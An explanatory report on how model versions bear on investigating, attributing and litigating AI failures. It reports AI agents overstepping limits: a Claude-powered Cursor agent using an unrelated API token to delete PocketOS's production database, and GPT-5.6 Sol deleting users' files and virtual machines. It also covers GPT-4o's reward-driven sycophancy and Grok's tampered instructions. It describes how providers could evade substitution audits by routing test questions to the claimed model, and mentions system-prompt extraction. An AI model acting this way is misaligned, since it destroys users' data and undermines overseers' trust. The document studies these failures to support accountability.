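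*CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tried a wider range of honest changes on coding agents, which write and run software for a user. Without swapping the model, the company behind such an agent may switch its reasoning on or off, change how randomly it picks words, or add project notes to its input. The paper compared several tests in 18 settings, each combining a claimed model with a type of coding task and the software around the model. Gao and colleagues' test kept to its promised false-alarm rate in only one setting, and the tool-choice test in none. Lu and colleagues had to rebuild the tool-choice test from its description, so their version may be worse than the original. But Wang and colleagues had varied only the system prompt, and they too warn that a failed test doesn't prove substitution.

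Collecting more evidence makes false accusations more likely. When Lu and colleagues compared honest services with a single standard setup, the rate of false accusations rose from 24% to 37% as they quadrupled the number of coding tasks. A larger sample makes a test better at finding any real difference, including one caused by a changed setting.

CertClaim deals with this by making the permitted settings part of the claim. It works like this:

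1. The tester lists the ways in which the company may run the model, usually six to nine of them.
2. The tester runs the genuine model in each of these ways and records several kinds of evidence, such as how the agent works through a task, how many calls it makes and how it answers separate test questions.
3. The tester collects the same evidence from the service, and rejects the company's claim only if none of the permitted settings can explain all of it.

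The last condition rules out some substitutions that would pass if each kind of evidence were checked separately. For example, a quantised copy might work through tasks like the genuine model with reasoning on, but answer the test questions like the genuine model with reasoning off. The copy fails because no single permitted setting fits both kinds of evidence.

CertClaim's false accusation rate was statistically consistent with its 5% target in all 18 settings. When comparing a randomly chosen substitute with a randomly chosen honest service, it gave the substitute the more suspicious score about 99% of the time. It performed worst on blends of the claimed model and a close relative.

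The guarantee covers only the settings on the list, which someone has to choose. Lu and colleagues accept the developer's official 8-bit copies as genuine but count a 4-bit copy as a substitute, even when the developer published it. Gao and colleagues accept only full-precision and 16-bit weights. A company could therefore pass one audit and fail the other with the same files, though neither choice is wrong. A customer who wants to hold a provider to a version name would do better to agree on such a list in the contract than to argue about it after something goes wrong.

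### Substituting only some of the answers

A company can lower its risk of detection by using the cheaper model for, say, one request in ten. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for this case. The tester runs the claimed model and calculates how improbable each of the service's answers would be if that model had written it:

```
z = (actual surprise - expected surprise) / standard deviation
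```

The "surprise" of a word is the negative logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gave it, and the surprise of an answer is the sum over its words. An ordinary answer has a z near 0. A substitute model's answer often has a high z because it contains a few words that the claimed model rarely produces.

An honest setup can also raise or lower z, but it tends to do so for all the answers together. So the tester adjusts the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words, until the average z is about 0. The tester then counts the answers that still have a z above 3. In one experiment, honest setups produced up to seven such answers in 200, so the service failed if it had eight or more.

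The researchers tried this on 26 ordinary honest endpoints, and none had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. They also simulated services that used a substitute model for 10% of 200 requests. The test caught these services at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and request types. But it caught none of them in one combination, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform and writing long answers.

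An audit costs less than 16 cents in API charges and takes a few minutes on one graphics processor. But the tester needs the claimed model's weights, so this method can't check a closed model. It also has the same problem with system prompts. One company disclosed that it added its own system prompt, and the test flagged the company in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.

### Hardware, proofs and secret word lists

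A hardware attestation covers only the software that started on the machine. If that software loads a weights file only when its hash matches an expected value, the attestation is also evidence of which model was loaded. An outsider then doesn't have to trust the company that runs the machine, but must still trust the chip's maker and whoever reviewed the software. Somebody also has to confirm that the hash belongs to the version named.

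A cryptographic proof of inference would remove the need to trust the chip. The company first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then supplies a mathematical proof with each answer that the answer came from running those weights. Anyone can check the proof, and it can't be wrong in the way a statistical test can. The obstacle has been the amount of computing needed to produce the proof. Gao and colleagues cite a system from 2022 that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image-recognition model, and in 2024 they judged such methods too slow for large language models. This evidence is too old to show how much computing a proof would take now.

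Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, propose putting a green-list watermark in the short summary of the model's reasoning that many services show next to the answer. An independent auditor gives each model its own secret list of words and trains a small add-on that makes those words more common in the summaries. The auditor can later check whether a summary fits the model the company named. The company has to cooperate at the start, but the auditor doesn't need to see its servers afterwards. The check covers only the summary, so it doesn't prove which model wrote the answer, since a different model could have written it.

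| Method | What a good result shows | What it costs | Whom one still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing behaviour | The service's recent answers resemble the reference model's | Often less than a dollar per audit | Whoever supplied the reference and chose the permitted settings |
| Hardware attestation | A genuine chip reported that particular software had started | Suitable chips and the company's cooperation | The chip's maker, the software's reviewers and whoever links the hash to a version |
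| Cryptographic proof | The committed weights produced this answer | The company's cooperation and heavy computing for each answer | The designers of the proof system and whoever links the weights to a version |
| Secret word list | The summary fits the named model | Extra training for each model and the company's cooperation | The auditor who holds the key |

### Why a test can't settle who wrote one past answer

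If the expert who examines the June refund record in October also tests the provider's service and it passes, the service was probably running the named model in October. The June answer could still have come from something else if the airline had used an alias or the provider had changed its setup over the summer. The provider may also have retired the June version by October, leaving the expert with no reference to test against.

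The expert's questions may not reach the same model as the airline's. A provider that recognises test questions can send them to the claimed model and everything else to a cheaper one. Lu and colleagues simulated this for CertClaim, which uses separate test questions. When the claimed model answered half of them, CertClaim's detection rate for two close copies of that model fell to 15% and 10%.

A failed test is also inconclusive. If the service used a substitute for 10% of its requests, the named model produced the other 90% of the answers, probably including the one about the refund.

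The wording of the answer rarely helps to identify the model, because many models could have written "You can apply within 90 days". Suppose the named model gives this false refund answer 3% of the time and the substitute gives it 4% of the time. If the expert starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the substitute wrote it, reading the answer raises that to only about 13%. Courts have to deal with such gaps too. In Getty Images' case against Stability AI, nobody could tie some of the outputs to a version.

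A watermark would be more useful here because it is evidence about that particular text. But people can imitate some watermarks to make a text look like the output of a model that didn't write it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues list this as a limitation of their own method. A provider accused over a watermarked text could reasonably ask how hard the watermark is to fake.

It is best to collect evidence before anyone needs it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues advise researchers who use unofficial services to repeat a few test questions every day or every few thousand requests, and to keep the raw answers with the endpoint's address and the model identifier. If an airline did the same, tests on 17 and 19 June would be much better evidence about an answer given on 18 June than a test in October, although a provider that mixed its models could still have used the cheaper one for that customer.

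## When an AI system fails, how much does the version explain?

Suppose everyone agrees which version generated the false statement that the airline's customer could claim a refund within 90 days. The expert still has to find out why. One way is to run a different version with the same question, system prompt, fare rules and settings. If both versions produce the false answer because the fare rules in the prompt are out of date, switching versions would not have helped the customer. If only the original version produces it, even though the prompt contains the correct rules, the version is part of the explanation.

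The same test works for any AI failure: with everything else held fixed, would a different model version have prevented the harm?

One rerun isn't enough to tell how much the version explains, because a model's answers vary. Suppose the original version gives the false answer in 40 of 100 reruns. If another version gives it in only 10, switching would have removed about three-quarters of the failures, but if the other version gives it in 38, switching would have made almost no difference. In the second case, an expert who ran the other version only once would probably get a correct answer and might wrongly blame the original version.

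Even if a different version would have prevented the harm, that doesn't clear anyone else, since one harm can have several such causes. A more accurate version might have prevented the chatbot's false answer about refunds, but so might an employee who checked its refund advice before launch.

A version label may not lead an investigator to the cause of a failure. In April 2025, OpenAI changed a model without changing its name. That August, some answers from Anthropic's models got worse, although the model names were correct and the weights had not changed.

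### A new model under an old name

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. It was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company could see by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. That night it reduced the problem by changing the system prompt. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

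OpenAI traced the fault to the last stage of training, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The company's early assessment was that this change and several others, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

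The version seems to pass the test, because the previous version behaved better in the same product. But the system prompt may also have contributed to the flattery. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted ChatGPT's system prompt before and after the rollback, and pointed to differences that could have caused it. However, OpenAI had already changed the prompt on Sunday and still thought it necessary to replace the model.

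The label would not have helped anyone find this out, because ChatGPT used the name GPT-4o for successive versions of the model. OpenAI had released five major updates under that name since May 2024, and didn't announce this one in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. A dated identifier on the screen would have revealed the switch.

Even a dated identifier would not have shown why OpenAI released the update. Before the launch, some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and a trial with a small number of users had gone well, so it released the update. It later described this as "the wrong call" and promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch. For anyone who wants to hold OpenAI to account, the decision to release the update matters at least as much as the reward signals.

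### The same weights, worse answers

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its status page, listed the affected versions and dates. One bug degraded a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4's answers between 5 August and 4 September, with a greater effect in the last week. Another affected some answers from Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 between 26 August and 5 September, and Anthropic later added Opus 3 to the list.

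Anthropic eventually found three bugs, none of them in the model's weights. Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs. A configuration error occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A fault in a compiler, the software that translates code for the chips, could make the system discard the most likely next word. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) noted that developers thought the incident showed how hard it is to run one service on three kinds of hardware.

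An investigator could easily misapply this test and wrongly blame the version for the first bug, because a customer who switched from Sonnet 4 to another Claude model in early August would have escaped it. The switch would have worked only because requests for the other model took a different route. To hold everything else fixed, the investigator would have to send those requests to the wrong servers too, and then the other model's advantage would probably disappear.

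The labels were accurate throughout, and they helped indirectly. If the same version answered well in July and badly in late August, something other than the weights must have changed. Customers could also use the list of versions and dates to find stored answers that might be worth checking again.

Anthropic had a similar problem the following spring, this time in its programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three causes:

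- On 4 March 2026 the company lowered the tool's default setting for how much the model reasons before it answers.
- On 26 March it introduced a bug into sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The software was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once when the user came back, but it went on doing so at every turn. Claude became forgetful and repetitive.
- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that limited most final answers to 100 words and the text between tool calls to 25.

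Customers who used the same models through the API had none of these problems, which suggested that the models were not at fault. For the third cause, Anthropic came close to running the test itself when it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and measured the effect on different versions. In one evaluation, the new line lowered the results of both Opus 4.6 and its successor, Opus 4.7, by 3%, so switching between them would not have helped.

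The relevant version number was Claude Code's. Anthropic fixed the second fault in version 2.1.101 and had fixed all three by 2.1.116. A programmer whose log recorded only "Claude Opus 4.6" could not have told whether a piece of work came before or after the fixes.

The model version did matter in code review. Anthropic uses Claude to review code changes, and after the incident it reran that review on the changes that had introduced the second bug. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not. A different version might therefore have prevented the harm by catching the bug in review, although changing the model that answered users would not have. Nobody outside Anthropic could have used Opus 4.7 in March, because it came out on 16 April.

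### Grok's instructions

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, telling it to give a particular response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI admitted the person had got around its usual review of such changes. The company promised extra checks, but Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that xAI didn't reveal what had happened to the staff responsible.

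A perfect record of the model version would have shown no change between 13 and 14 May. To find the cause, an investigator would have needed the history of the system prompt, including who had edited it.

The antisemitic posts that followed in July had a less obvious cause. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI traced them to an update on the night of 7 July to code that ran before a post reached the model. The update brought back some old instructions and was live for 16 hours. One instruction told Grok not to worry about offending "politically correct" people. Others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering and to keep the reply engaging, so it tended to answer hateful posts with hateful replies.

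xAI said it had identified these lines by removing and changing parts of the instructions and watching what happened. That is the same kind of experiment as the version test, but with the instructions as the thing that varies. It gives good reason to blame the instructions. It doesn't establish whether another version of Grok would have resisted them, and xAI's statement doesn't mention trying one.

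A version log would at least have let outsiders check Talia Ringer's suspicion that xAI had quietly switched to Grok 4. If the log had shown the same version on 6 and 8 July, they could have ruled out a switch within minutes. Instead they had to wait until late that Friday for an explanation and take xAI's word for it.

Grok 4 had different faults, and the model seems to have played a larger part in them. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web and picked up a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion, it searched for what xAI or Elon Musk had said. xAI said it had adjusted the prompts in response (quoted in Willison, 2025), but also that "a fix to the underlying model" was on its way (reported in The Decoder, 2025). A different version, a better prompt or no web search might each have prevented the harm.

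### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, was using an AI agent for a routine job in the company's staging environment, which is a separate copy of the system for testing. The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes what happened next:

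1. The agent found that some login credentials didn't match.
2. It looked for an API token, a kind of password for software, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the job. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
3. It used the token to send one command to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The command deleted a storage volume, and the volume held the live database.
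4. Railway's API carried out the command without asking for confirmation. The backups in the same volume disappeared as well.

The deletion took nine seconds. On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the businesses had no record of their bookings. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old, so he spent the day helping the businesses rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

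The data came back a few days later. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway keeps disaster backups away from its main servers, and it recovered the database using its own systems. Abdelwahab disputes Crane's claim that every Railway token has unlimited powers. Railway offered narrower tokens, but this one had access to the whole account, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway had not made the choice clear. Railway's dashboard also gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API deleted the volume immediately.

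News reports named the model prominently. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) mentions Claude twice but not Railway, although the article explains that Crane put more of the blame on Railway. Crane had asked readers to see the incident as a failure of Cursor, of Railway and of the way Railway stored backups, and he put off discussing the model's share of the blame. He still named the version because he expected the companies to reply that he should have used a better model, and he wanted to show that he was already paying for Anthropic's best one.

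Each party could have changed something.

| Party | Possible change | Likely effect if nothing else had changed |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Keep the token off the computer where the agent was working | The agent could not have used it |
| PocketOS | Keep a recent backup with a different company | The deletion would have cost hours of data instead of months |
| Cursor | Require a person's approval for any command that destroys data | Crane could have refused, provided the rule covered commands to Railway |
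| Anthropic | Train the model to stop and ask when credentials don't match | The deletion would have been less likely, by an unknown amount |
| Railway | Give new tokens narrow powers by default | The command would have failed |
| Railway | Delay deletions through the API by 48 hours | Crane, who noticed within ten minutes, could have undone it |
| Railway | Keep backups visible and separate from the volume | PocketOS could have restored recent data the same day |

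Crane accepts that PocketOS was partly to blame. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer." Cursor had advertised "Destructive Guardrails" that could stop such commands, but Crane's experience suggests that PocketOS was in practice relying on written instructions, which a model can fail to follow.

A different version might well have prevented the deletion by asking Crane about the credentials. None of the accounts describes a rerun, so nobody can say how likely this was. To test it fairly, someone would have to rebuild the staging environment with a dummy database and token, start the agent many times from the moment before it found the mismatch, and count the deletions with Opus 4.6 and with another model.

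But even a much safer version would have left PocketOS exposed, because any other model, a faulty script or a tired programmer could have sent the same command with the same token. The 48-hour delay would have protected PocketOS against all of them. The version may help explain why the agent sent the command, but it explains very little about why one command could do so much damage. Railway has since added the delay to its API, which required no change to any model.

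Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. Its reply, which Crane calls a confession, lists the rules it had broken and says it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. The reply doesn't support PC Gamer's conclusion that the AI "knew" it was going against its guidelines. A language model answers such a question by continuing the conversation, which by then contained the command, the rules and a request for an explanation. It would probably have produced a plausible account of a guess even if nothing like a guess had led to the command. The apology that Grok generated in January 2026 is no better evidence of what xAI was doing.

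Parts of the confession can lead an investigator to better evidence. The command log shows which token the agent used and what it deleted. Crane compared the rules the agent quoted with Cursor's published prompt and PocketOS's own instructions, and found them consistent. Any text the agent wrote before it sent the command would also be better evidence than its later explanation, though the earlier text can be misleading too.

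### When the same version fails again

It is hard to tell from a single incident whether a version has a general fault or the user was unlucky. Several incidents with the same version are much more informative, and version records are most valuable in such cases.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July 2026. The next day, the investor Matt Shumer reported that the model had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. Within days, the developer Bruno Lemos reported that it had wiped a live database. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes a third case, involving a developer named Kudish, who recovered from backups. Because all three named the version, other users could see a pattern and take precautions.

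OpenAI then looked into a handful of these reports. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on its programming tool Codex, explained that the model would try to point `$HOME`, the setting that holds the location of a user's personal files, to a temporary folder, but sometimes deleted the personal files instead. According to his explanation, quoted in Willison (2026), this happened mostly when users had given Codex full access to the computer, with no sandbox to confine it and no automatic review of risky commands. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* reports that OpenAI planned to change the instructions it sends to the model, steer users towards safer permission settings and add further safeguards, all of which change the system around the weights.

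The victims had more in common than the version, and other models had done much the same thing. In December 2025, Claude Code deleted most of the files on a user's Mac by including the home folder in a cleanup command (Willison, 2025). In March 2026, a user of Codex with GPT-5.4 lost files from the desktop and several projects. That user's report, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* (2026), usefully lists the app, the model, the operating system and the fact that Codex had full access. Counting such reports wouldn't show which version is more dangerous, because a popular new model attracts more users and more attention.

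OpenAI had better evidence from running the version test on a large scale. For its safety report on GPT-5.6, it took the beginnings of real programming sessions inside the company and had both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol continue each one from the same point. A monitoring model then rated how badly each continuation departed from what the user wanted. GPT-5.6 Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission, although both versions did so rarely.

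The experiment used simulated tools because OpenAI could not let the models delete real files again. The simulation was fairly realistic. When OpenAI asked a model to tell a simulated session from the real one, it chose wrongly 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. OpenAI saw a similar increase when it monitored its staff's actual use. In one real case, a user asked GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so it ran the cleanup on three others, which may have destroyed unsaved work.

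OpenAI published these findings before the July deletions. A victim who finds GPT-5.6 Sol in the log can look up the report, see that OpenAI knew of the tendency, and ask why full access was still available without automatic review. It would be hard to connect the deletion to the report if the log contained only "Codex".

After an update in August 2026, OpenAI was running two versions called GPT-5.6 Sol, distinguished only by their month of release. A report from September that names GPT-5.6 Sol could refer to either.

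### Recalling software by version

Car regulators already use version records the way supporters hope AI regulators will. In December 2023, two of Waymo's driverless taxis hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix, minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling the pickup at an odd angle, and the software in both taxis wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. Waymo updated its fleet and filed a recall of the old software with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

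In May 2025 Waymo recalled software again, this time because its cars could hit gates, chains and similar barriers. The recall covered 1,212 vehicles running software released before 7 November 2024. Waymo had already installed a newer version in all of them, but the filing put on public record which software had the defect, how many vehicles had used it and what the company had done about it.

A provider of hosted models could do something similar, and getting a fix to users would be easier. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o, for example, reached ChatGPT's users in about a day. A provider's logs should also show which customers have used a particular version, so it could warn them all.

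The comparison also fails because Waymo controls the cars, the sensors and the software, and can test a correction in the same kind of car that had the fault. A hosted model, by contrast, runs inside thousands of products whose prompts, tools and permissions the provider may never have seen. A version that deletes files in one product may be harmless in another that gives it no access to files. A recall of Claude Opus 4.6 would have taught PocketOS's competitors little if their own tokens could still delete everything.

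Replacing a model is also a much less precise repair. A new version may fix one behaviour and change many others, as OpenAI found when several apparently good changes combined to make GPT-4o sycophantic. A company that had tested its refund chatbot on the old version would have to test it again on the new one. And if the weights are public, the provider can't replace the copies people have already downloaded.

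Recalls also depend on somebody deciding what counts as a defect. That is fairly clear when a car drives into a gate, but less so when a model deletes something it shouldn't in, say, one session in 10,000, and the user has turned off the protections that would usually stop it.

### What incident reports record

Ezell and colleagues propose putting exact versions in every incident report, which would make repeated faults easier to find. Existing databases only partly do this.

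The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, often includes the version. *Incident 1469*, on PocketOS, has Claude Opus 4.6 in its title. *Incident 1671* (2026), on Shumer's lost files, lists GPT-5.6 Sol under "implicated AI systems", beside the product OpenAI Codex and broad categories such as "Large language models". The list has no separate place for a dated identifier or the version of Codex. The database also groups incidents that have the same causes, harms and AI system as "variants" of the first. Editors can do this reliably only if they know which system each report is about.

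The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news of AI incidents. Its entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* has fields for the industry, the type of harm, the people affected and the AI's task, but none for the model. Claude Opus 4.6 appears only in a summary that an AI wrote from the news coverage. The headline and summary of another entry, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), refer to "GPT-5.6", which is a family of three models. Only the explanation further down names the specific model, Sol.

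Official forms vary more in what they cover. NHTSA's 2021 order on crashes involving automated driving required companies to report the system's hardware and software versions, although they could keep these from the public as business secrets. Providers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to identify the model involved in a serious incident, the chain of events and the root cause. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires less and doesn't require the version. A company reporting a critical safety incident must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description, and say whether it involved the company's internal use of a model.

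These gaps matter most for small harms. A single lost folder or false answer about a refund will not prompt an investigation, and people will recognise a common fault only if they can sort hundreds of minor reports by version.

### Keeping old versions for a rerun

The version test also requires access to the old version. The sycophantic GPT-4o was in service for only about five days, so by the end of April outsiders could no longer rerun a conversation from that week. In February 2026, OpenAI withdrew the whole GPT-4o line from ChatGPT, along with four other models. Silberling (2026) reported in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* that GPT-4o was by then at the centre of several lawsuits.

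A company can keep a model's weights after withdrawing it from a product. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. This makes a later rerun possible, but it doesn't give customers, researchers or courts access to the weights. Serving old models takes up expensive hardware, so companies have good reason to stop, but they could still let investigators run a retired version for a limited time, or run agreed tests for them and hand over the results.

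The weights alone would often not be enough to reproduce a failure, because the rest of the system has to match too. Rerunning Claude Sonnet 4 from its stored weights would not reproduce the routing error of August 2025, and rerunning Grok without the old instructions would probably not reveal the cause of its July posts. In spring 2026, Anthropic took more than a week to find the bug that made Claude forgetful, even though it still had every model version involved. Many of its staff were using a different build of Claude Code from the public, and two unrelated experiments hid the bug.

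## When does legal liability turn on the version?

Someone harmed by an AI output can win a case without knowing which version produced it, as Jake Moffatt did against Air Canada. Others lose because they can't tie an output to a version. Whether they need to identify the version depends mainly on whom they sue and what they have to prove.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty Images licenses photographs. The previews on its websites carry a visible watermark, a grey banner with the name Getty Images or iStock, and customers who pay get a copy without it. These banners are unrelated to the hidden watermarks that AI providers put into text. In January 2023 Getty sued Stability AI, a British company whose model Stable Diffusion generates pictures from written descriptions. Some of those pictures had a garbled Getty or iStock watermark because the model had learned from watermarked photographs.

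Getty dropped much of its case during the trial, including the claim that Stability had infringed copyright by training the model, since it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. It kept its trade mark claims, which the High Court of Justice in London assessed separately for each version in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025). Both companies accepted that Getty had to show, for each version, that at least one picture with a Getty watermark and one with an iStock watermark had probably appeared in the UK. The versions had different training data and filters, so they might differ in whether they produced watermarks.

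The version numbers were a poor guide to which models were related. Versions 1.1 to 1.4 (v1.x in the judgment) came out in August 2022. Version 2.0, which Stability trained from scratch, followed in November 2022. Version 1.6 appeared a year later and was more than a small update to 1.4, since it had the architecture of a later model called SD XL.

Getty had collected 26 Getty-watermarked pictures that members of the public had made, but it could name the model version for only six. It said that five came from version 2.1, though it conceded that one of these was too blurred to count. The sixth came from SD XL, but it was dated 4 March 2023, more than a month before the public could use any version of XL, and it had appeared in a chat between Stability staff. The judge, Joanna Smith, found that it came from a development version, so it wasn't evidence about the weights that Stability later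 released.

For the other pictures, Getty asked the judge to work out the version from the circumstances. She did so where the dates allowed it. Somebody had posted four pictures on 27 August 2022, five days after the public release, so they must have come from v1.x. She couldn't tell which of the four v1.x versions had made them, but that didn't matter for this purpose. She refused where a picture might have come from version 1.5, which was not part of the case, or from either v1.x or v2.x. She also refused to attribute a picture whose sender had complained about "AI systems like Stable Diffusion, DALL-E and Midjourney", because Stability doesn't make DALL-E or Midjourney.

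Getty's solicitors also tried to make the models produce watermarks. They succeeded with every version they tried from 1.2 to 2.1. All 2,600 attempts with XL and 1.6 failed, although separate tests for another part of the case produced one watermark from XL and three from 1.6. The judge gave those four watermarks no weight. Most of the prompts were copies or rewordings of Getty's own captions, and she had seen no evidence that real users wrote prompts like that. Stability's internal chats showed staff removing watermarks from the training data before XL came out, and Getty's searches of Reddit, Twitter and Discord had found no XL watermarks after its release.

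Better evidence may have existed among the more than 243 million pictures Stability held that customers had made with DreamStudio, its image-generation website. Stability's lawyers said that transferring them would take 472 hours and storing them would be very expensive, and Getty agreed not to ask for them. The judge later said that Getty could not complain about the result.

Her conclusions differed by version and by the way users got hold of it:

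| Version | How users reached it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| v1.x | Download from pages run by CompVis, a research group | Stability not liable |
| v1.x | Stability's own online services | Infringement of the iStock marks |
| v2.x | Download from Stability's pages, or its online services | Infringement of the Getty Images marks |
| SD XL and 1.6 | Any | Claim dismissed |

Even the successful claims relied on a few example pictures. The judge could not say how many similar pictures UK users had seen, and she called her findings "both historic and extremely limited in scope".

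### The same weights from two places

The first two rows of the table concern the same weights. CompVis, then at a university in Munich, published v1.x on its own pages at GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers share code and models. Stability had paid for the computing, helped develop the model and announced the release on its website, linking to those pages. Its chief executive had written to potential backers about "our" model. Getty argued that these facts made the release Stability's.

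The judge disagreed, ruling that the links told people where to find the model but didn't make Stability its publisher. The licence for v1.x named two researchers "and contributors" as the copyright owners, whereas the licence for 2.0 named Stability. But Stability admitted that it had offered v1.x through its API and version 1.4 through DreamStudio, and it was responsible for pictures made through those services.

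So if a user in London had made an infringing picture with version 1.4, even with a perfect record of the weights, deciding whether Stability was liable would have required knowing whether the user had run a downloaded copy or used DreamStudio. Two weeks before the release, Apolinário Passos, an engineer apparently from Hugging Face, warned of a similar problem in a group chat. If someone made horrible things with the open model, Passos wrote, people would blame "Stable Diffusion", and it would be hard to explain that Stability's filtered service of the same name was something else. Passos suggested giving the research model a different name.

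A company may not always avoid liability by letting a partner publish its model. Getty expressly chose not to argue that Stability was jointly liable for CompVis's actions. A claimant who did argue that, with evidence of a common plan, might get a different result.

The release channel also affected Getty's remaining copyright claim, that Stability had imported an infringing copy into the UK. Under Getty's argument, a model enters the country when somebody downloads it there, but not when somebody uses it on a server abroad. Getty's import claim over v1.x was therefore bound to fail once the judge found that Stability was not responsible for the CompVis pages. The claim over the later versions failed for a reason unrelated to the version. The judge held that the model was not an "infringing copy" because its weights don't store any of Getty's photographs.

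### Who put the watermark there?

Stability also argued that the user, not the company, was responsible for each picture. Trade mark law only applies to someone who "uses" the mark, which requires active behaviour and some control over the use. European courts had held that Google doesn't use a mark when an advertiser buys it as a search keyword, and that Amazon doesn't use one by storing a seller's perfume. Stability said it likewise merely supplied a tool.

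The judge found that Stability had used the marks. Users choose the prompt but don't control the training data, and Stability had chosen the data and filters for v2.x. Hany Farid, Getty's expert, contrasted the model with Photoshop, where the user decides every pixel. Stability had itself argued that nobody wants a watermark, because it spoils the picture. That made it hard to argue that users were in control when one appeared. The v2.x licence stated that users were accountable for their output, but the judge didn't think this removed Stability's control.

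She left open that the answer might differ where users deliberately seek the harmful result, for example by asking for a violent image. That reasoning could matter well beyond trade marks, since providers often respond to complaints by citing the user's prompt.

Lawyers see the need for version evidence as one of the main practical points of the case. Mondaq's *Getty Images v Stability AI Focus on Trade Mark Infringement* lists realistic user behaviour and a link to particular model versions among the things future claimants will need.

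On 16 December 2025, in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the High Court of Justice let Getty appeal on the copyright question but refused Stability permission to challenge the trade mark findings. Stability could still ask the Court of Appeal directly for permission, as IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* explains. Getty was due to argue its copyright appeal there in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. That appeal is about what counts as an infringing copy, so it doesn't put the version-by-version trade mark findings at risk. By December 2025 Stability had retired all the versions concerned.

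### Product liability and the safer version

Most people harmed by an AI system have no trade mark to rely on. If they sue the provider, they will often do so under product liability law, which makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products.

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, and courts recognise three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its own design, like a cracked bottle. It has a design defect if every copy is unreasonably dangerous, and a warning defect if the maker should have told buyers about a risk and didn't. A damaged copy of a model's weights might count as a manufacturing defect, but most complaints about chatbots concern design or warnings. The claimant also has to show causation, meaning the injury would probably not have happened without the defect.

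Courts have not resolved whether a chatbot is a product, because the law has traditionally treated words and ideas differently from things. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over Character.AI, a chatbot app, to proceed only where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the claims.

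Many states judge a design by comparing it with a safer one. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential 1998 summary of American law, the claimant must point to a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk. Claimants have a lighter burden in California. Once they show that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

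A claimant suing over a car or a ladder usually pays an engineer to draw up an alternative design, but an AI provider may have already built one as another version of the model.

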